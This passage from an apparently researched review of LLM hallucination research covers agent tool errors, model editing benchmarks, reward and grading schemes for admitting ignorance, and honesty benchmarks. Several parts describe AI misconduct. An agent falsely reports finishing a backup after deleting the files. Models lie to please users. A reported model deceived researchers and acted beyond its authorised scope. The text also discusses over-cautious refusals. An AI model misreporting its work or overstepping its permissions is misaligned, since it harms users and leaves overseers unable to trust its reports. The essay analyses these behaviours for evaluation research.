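Switching from text to speech lowered scores slightly in English and greatly in Cantonese, so a test of spoken English would badly underestimate the problem in other languages. Speech recognition errors probably explain much of the drop, but the text and audio systems are different versions and may also differ in factual knowledge. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a single model that accepts both text and audio, dropped only 5 points on average, from 38.2% to 33.2%.

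Phi-4-Multimodal answered 56.5% of the spoken English questions but only 28.7% of the written ones. It could therefore produce many of the answers that it missed when the questions were written, so a low score on text doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either.

The Russian results show why a judge needs testing in each language. Du and colleagues also scored answers by word overlap with the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.7 on this measure for written Russian questions, about 20 points higher than the judge's score. In English, the two scores differed by about 3 points. The other four models showed a similar pattern in Russian. When GPT-4o-mini answered the Russian questions in all eight languages, the judge's average score rose to 58.7%, so reading Russian was not the main difficulty. Either the models wrote worse answers in Russian or the judge marked them too harshly,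 and only human labels could show which.

Du and colleagues also tested a way to transfer knowledge between languages, which the survey had asked for. They trained a model to transcribe a spoken question, translate it into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. With five question-answering training examples in each new language, the model averaged 40.3%, level with the audio version of GPT-4o-mini. It did better than GPT-4o-mini in Cantonese (27.0%) and worse in English (60.5%).

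### Tools and agents

The survey mainly treats tools as a remedy for hallucination. For example, it describes FacTool, which checks facts with a search engine, checks programs by running code, and looks up academic references in Google Scholar.

Their warnings about retrieved evidence conflict. One way to stop a model from neglecting a page that contradicts its training is to compare its token probabilities with and without the page, then favour tokens that the page makes more likely. This helps if the page is right, but makes the model more likely to repeat a falsehood if the page is wrong. Retrieving more pages may not help, because the model can overlook the relevant one in a long text.

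Agents add errors of their own:

- An agent may call a tool that does not exist, or supply an invented argument such as a made-up customer number.
- It may misread a result, for example by treating an error message as success.
- It may report work that it did not do.
- It may build on an early mistake, as in hallucination snowballing, but with actions as well as words.

Most of these errors fit the survey's definitions if the tools' results count as part of the model's input. An invented tool conflicts with the list of tools the agent received, and a false report conflicts with the earlier record. The harm can be greater with agents, because an agent may have deleted a file or sent a payment before anyone reads its answer.

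Suppose a user asks an agent to back up a folder of 300 files and then delete the original.

1. The agent runs the copy command, which stops with the message "disk full, 212 files copied".
2. The agent deletes the original folder.
3. It tells the user that it has backed up all 300 files and deleted the original.

The final message is plausible and could not be disproved with an encyclopedia. Only the record shows that 88 files are gone. Conversely, an agent whose database query fails may guess a sales total correctly, and a check of the final answer alone would reward the guess. The record should come from the software that runs the tools, because the agent's own account may be false. The model's written reasoning cannot replace the record either, since Zhang and colleagues note that reasoning steps can be hallucinated.

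Small error rates matter in long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error at each step, and the errors are independent, it will finish a 100-step task without an uncorrected error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Agents that notice and repair their mistakes will do better. A good test therefore records where the first error occurred and whether the agent recovered from it.

To find out what causes these errors, researchers can hold a task fixed and change one thing at a time. They can remove a tool the task needs and count how often the agent invents a replacement. They can make a command fail and check whether the agent reports it, or plant a false page among true ones and trace its effect through later steps. An automatic judge can label the results if people have validated it on records of actions, which differ considerably from the short answers used to test most judges.

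People can catch some false reports by measuring the result. Suppose a user asks an agent for a faster way to train a small model, and the agent reports that its method halves the training time. The user can time both methods. If the new one saves only 5%, the report was wrong, though the cause could be either poor statistical judgement or hallucination.

Many tasks that people give to agents have no such measure, and there a reader who trusts the write-up may never discover the error.

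## Correcting facts, admitting ignorance and deciding on release

Developers can reduce a model's false statements by correcting specific errors or by training it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Zhang and colleagues review both approaches but do not say when to prefer one. Developers can correct an error only if someone has already found it and knows the right answer. Training a model to admit ignorance could also help with the far larger number of questions that nobody has checked.

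### Editing stored facts

The survey describes two kinds of model editing. One adds a small extra network to the model. The other changes some of the model's own parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, explain how to change parameters using the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", which a model completes with "French". To make it answer "English", a typical method takes three steps:

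1. Find the word and the layer of the network that most affect the answer. The word is often the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux".
2. Work out what signal that layer would have to produce for the model to answer "English".
3. Change the layer's parameters so that "Darrieux" produces this signal, while unrelated text produces the same signals as before.

Darrieux was a French actress, so this edit replaces a true answer with a false one. Researchers often test editing this way, but such tests do not show whether editing can fix a model's real mistakes.

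In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that earlier tests also did not check that the model was wrong before the edit. On three common test sets, Llama2-7B already answered 37% to 61% of the questions correctly, so a score near 100% after editing overstated how many errors the edits had fixed.

They built HalluEditBench to avoid this. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed questions with more than one right answer. They then asked three small open models the remaining questions and, for each model, kept the ones it got wrong. The benchmark has about 2,000 errors per model, more than 6,000 in all, from nine domains that include health, business and geography.

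Some methods did much worse on these real errors. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, had scored close to 100% on the older tests but corrected only about 60% of the errors in two of the three models. The two most successful methods did not change the model's parameters. ICE puts the new fact in the prompt, and GRACE keeps edits in a separate memory.

Even successful edits often failed to carry over to related questions. If an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, the model should also change its answer about where the chief scientist was born, from Russia to Poland. Most methods left models less accurate on such questions than before editing. ICE helped slightly, but models edited with it easily abandoned the corrected answer when a user told them it was wrong. The survey's problem of making edits hold through several steps of reasoning therefore remained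 open.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured an average success rate of 38.5% for six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong. Earlier work had reported about 96%. Much of the difference came from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words while the model writes its answer. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, the tester replaces it with "Horacio" and asks only for the next word. Earlier testers also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any false statements that followed.

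The average covers success rates from 61% for FT-M to 1% for GRACE, although GRACE had done best at correcting errors in HalluEditBench. Yang and colleagues found that models edited with GRACE often gave the right answer and then added false information, so its score may depend heavily on how much of the output a tester counts. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

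Liu, Xu and their co-authors then asked whether an edited model had learned the new fact. They applied nine editing methods to two small models and added "not" to the test sentences. On one dataset, after editing with a method called MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer 98% of the time after "is" and 69% after "is not". On another dataset, Llama gave the new answer after "is not" only 4% to 8% of the time, so they overstate the result when they write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets.

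Their other test is more convincing. After MEMIT editing, Qwen2.5 7B completed sentences from one dataset with the new answer 93% of the time, but when asked whether the full statement was true, it confirmed this only 37% of the time. The edits changed the model's completions more than its true-or-false answers. The planted answers were false and may conflict with other facts the model has learned, so true corrections could hold better, though HalluEditBench suggests that they also generalise poorly.

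A newer result is more positive but concerns a narrow problem. Models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on for each of three open models. The training rewards real package names, penalises invented ones and discourages other changes in behaviour. Invented names fell by 79.9% on the prompts used for editing and by 65.4% on new prompts of the same type, but by only 12.8% when the models wrote code.

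This method teaches the model to distinguish real names from invented ones in general, which may be why it carried over to new prompts better than single-fact edits usually do. It also depends on a complete list of real packages. A program with that list can check every name before installing anything, although this check would not detect an invented name that an attacker had already registered. Few subjects have such a list, so editing is most useful for known errors that matter enough to fix individually.

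### Rewards for admitting ignorance

The survey's alternative is honesty-oriented training. Its simplest form adds examples whose correct response is "Sorry, I don't know" to the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues argue that models trained on such examples may not decline unfamiliar kinds of questions, and that the examples reflect the annotators' ignorance rather than the model's. An annotator who has never heard of Afonso II may teach the model to decline a question that it could answer.

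They prefer reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and receives a reward for each. The model can then discover the limits of its own knowledge, so nobody has to guess them. The argument is plausible, but they cite no experiment comparing the two methods. Developers can also reduce the annotator problem by asking the model each question several times and writing "I don't know" as the answer only where it keeps failing.

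Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a reward table that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in 2023:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, stated outright | +1 |
| Right, but hedged | +0.5 |
| Declines to answer | 0 |
| Wrong, but hedged | −2 |
| Wrong, stated outright | −4 |

Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right. Its average rewards are

outright: *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

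hedged: 0.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 2.5*p* − 2

The hedged reward is exactly half the outright reward. When *p* is above 80%, both are positive and answering outright earns more. Below 80%, both are negative and declining is better. At exactly 80%, all three choices earn zero. Hedging is therefore never the best choice, even though Zhang and colleagues describe the table as a way to encourage models to express uncertainty.

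Reducing the penalty for a hedged wrong answer from −2 to −1 fixes this. Hedging then earns 1.5*p* − 1, which beats declining when *p* is above 2/3 and beats answering outright when *p* is below 6/7, or about 86%.

| Chance of being right | Outright | Hedged, −2 if wrong | Hedged, −1 if wrong | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
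| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |

With the other rewards unchanged, hedging is best for some range of *p* if the penalty for a hedged wrong answer is smaller than 2. The calculation assumes that the model learns to estimate *p* and to maximise its average reward, but training guarantees neither.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that rewards can make a model too cautious. In their example, ChatGPT described an obscure film, *The Only Thing*, as a "captivating drama", but when asked for its genre said it knew of no such film. They conclude that the model could have answered correctly but declined to. The example is weak evidence, because the plot in the first reply seems invented and "drama" is a safe guess for almost any film, so the second reply may have been the more honest one. A test for over-caution would count how often the model declines questions that it reliably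 answers correctly when it has to answer.

### Why tests reward guessing

Public tests can work against training models to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations arise from the statistics of training and then persist because most tests reward guessing.

Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one that has had only its initial training) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Facts that appear only once suggest that many others do not appear at all. A base model imitates the training text, where birthdays are stated confidently, so it makes up the ones missing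 from that text.

The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by *N*. *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. With *s* = 20%, *δ* = 0 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least about 18%. With one million examples, this minimum falls to about 8%. The simple version of the rule is therefore an approximation for very large amounts of text.

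The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and declined everything else. But it would imitate the training text poorly, so *δ* would be large.

They also prove a link between recognising falsehoods and writing them, which the survey had left open. If someone uses the model's probabilities to sort a mixture of valid statements and random errors, the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of sorting mistakes, less some correction terms. A score on a discrimination benchmark such as HaluEval can't be converted into a hallucination rate this way, because the sorting uses the probability of each statement, not the model's reply to a question about it.

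Later training could teach a model to decline to answer, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading. Giving the model a search engine does not change this incentive, since guessing still scores better on average than declining when the search fails.

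They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then pays only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. At a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the same as Schulman's penalty for an outright wrong answer. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

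Stating the threshold is better than using a hidden penalty, because a model can then adapt to the risk in each task. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme treats all errors as equally serious and ignores partial uncertainty, such as answering "in autumn" when asked for a date. They offer no experiment showing that new grading rules would reduce hallucination. Developers already choose their own training rewards, so the effect would depend on how much they care about public rankings.

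### A test that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, shows how much the scoring rule matters. It gives a model one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. Its index is therefore the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46. It must therefore have answered 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its other figures can be estimated from these two.

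| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | about 37% |
| Index | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Score with a penalty of 4 | −20 | about 40 |

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading would put Fable 5.1 nine points ahead of Gemini. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer puts Gemini ahead by eight points, and Schulman's penalty of 4 would put Gemini ahead by about 60. The last comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, which might have declined to answer more often if the instructions had set an 80% confidence threshold. The index corresponds to a 50% threshold, which is too low for a question about a drug dose.

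The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Fable's 69% is therefore 22/(22 + 10), not the share of all its answers that were false. Counting only answers that were right or wrong, about 24% of Fable's were wrong, compared with about 7% of Gemini's. As with FActScore, a model can improve its rate by declining more questions, so the rate means little unless accuracy is reported too. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on the index.

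Memorised questions do not seem to have distorted the results much. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.991.

### Honesty is more than accuracy

Developers often train models to be "helpful, honest and harmless". Zhang and colleagues define honesty in this standard too narrowly when they write that it "just refers to the minimization of hallucinations". If a model has learned that Afonso II's mother was Urraca and gives that answer, it is mistaken but not dishonest. A model is dishonest if it has learned the right answer, Dulce, but says "Urraca" to please an insistent user. Both produce the same fact-conflicting hallucination, but teaching the second model the correct fact wouldn't help, because it has already learned it.

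The survey describes evidence that the distinction matters. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement was true, and they argue that a model may "know" that its own statement is false. The classifier could be detecting something other than belief, so a test of behaviour is also useful.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first uses neutral questions to find out what a model consistently states as true, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. It counts a lie when the model's statement contradicts that earlier belief, so a model can be honest by this measure even if the belief is false. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. The method infers belief from the model's answers, so it could miss a model that lied consistently in both settings.

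### What users need to know before release

Zhang and colleagues consider uncertainty "crucial in developing trustworthy LLMs", but a stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Developers therefore need to check calibration on the finished product.

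A developer could briefly tell users how often the model is wrong when it answers and how often it declines to answer, with separate figures for important subjects and languages. Users of an agent also need a record of its actions, because good calibration on factual questions does not show that the agent will report truthfully what it did.

OpenAI faced this wider problem in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model was expected to handle tasks without human help much better than GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, however, it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope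 and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

A high score on AA-Omniscience would not have resolved either concern. A model can know a great deal, decline questions it cannot answer, and still use an account without permission or give a false report of its work. This press coverage does not establish whether each false report was a lie or a mistake. Developers need to know which to choose a remedy, but a user who relies on the report could suffer the same harm either way.
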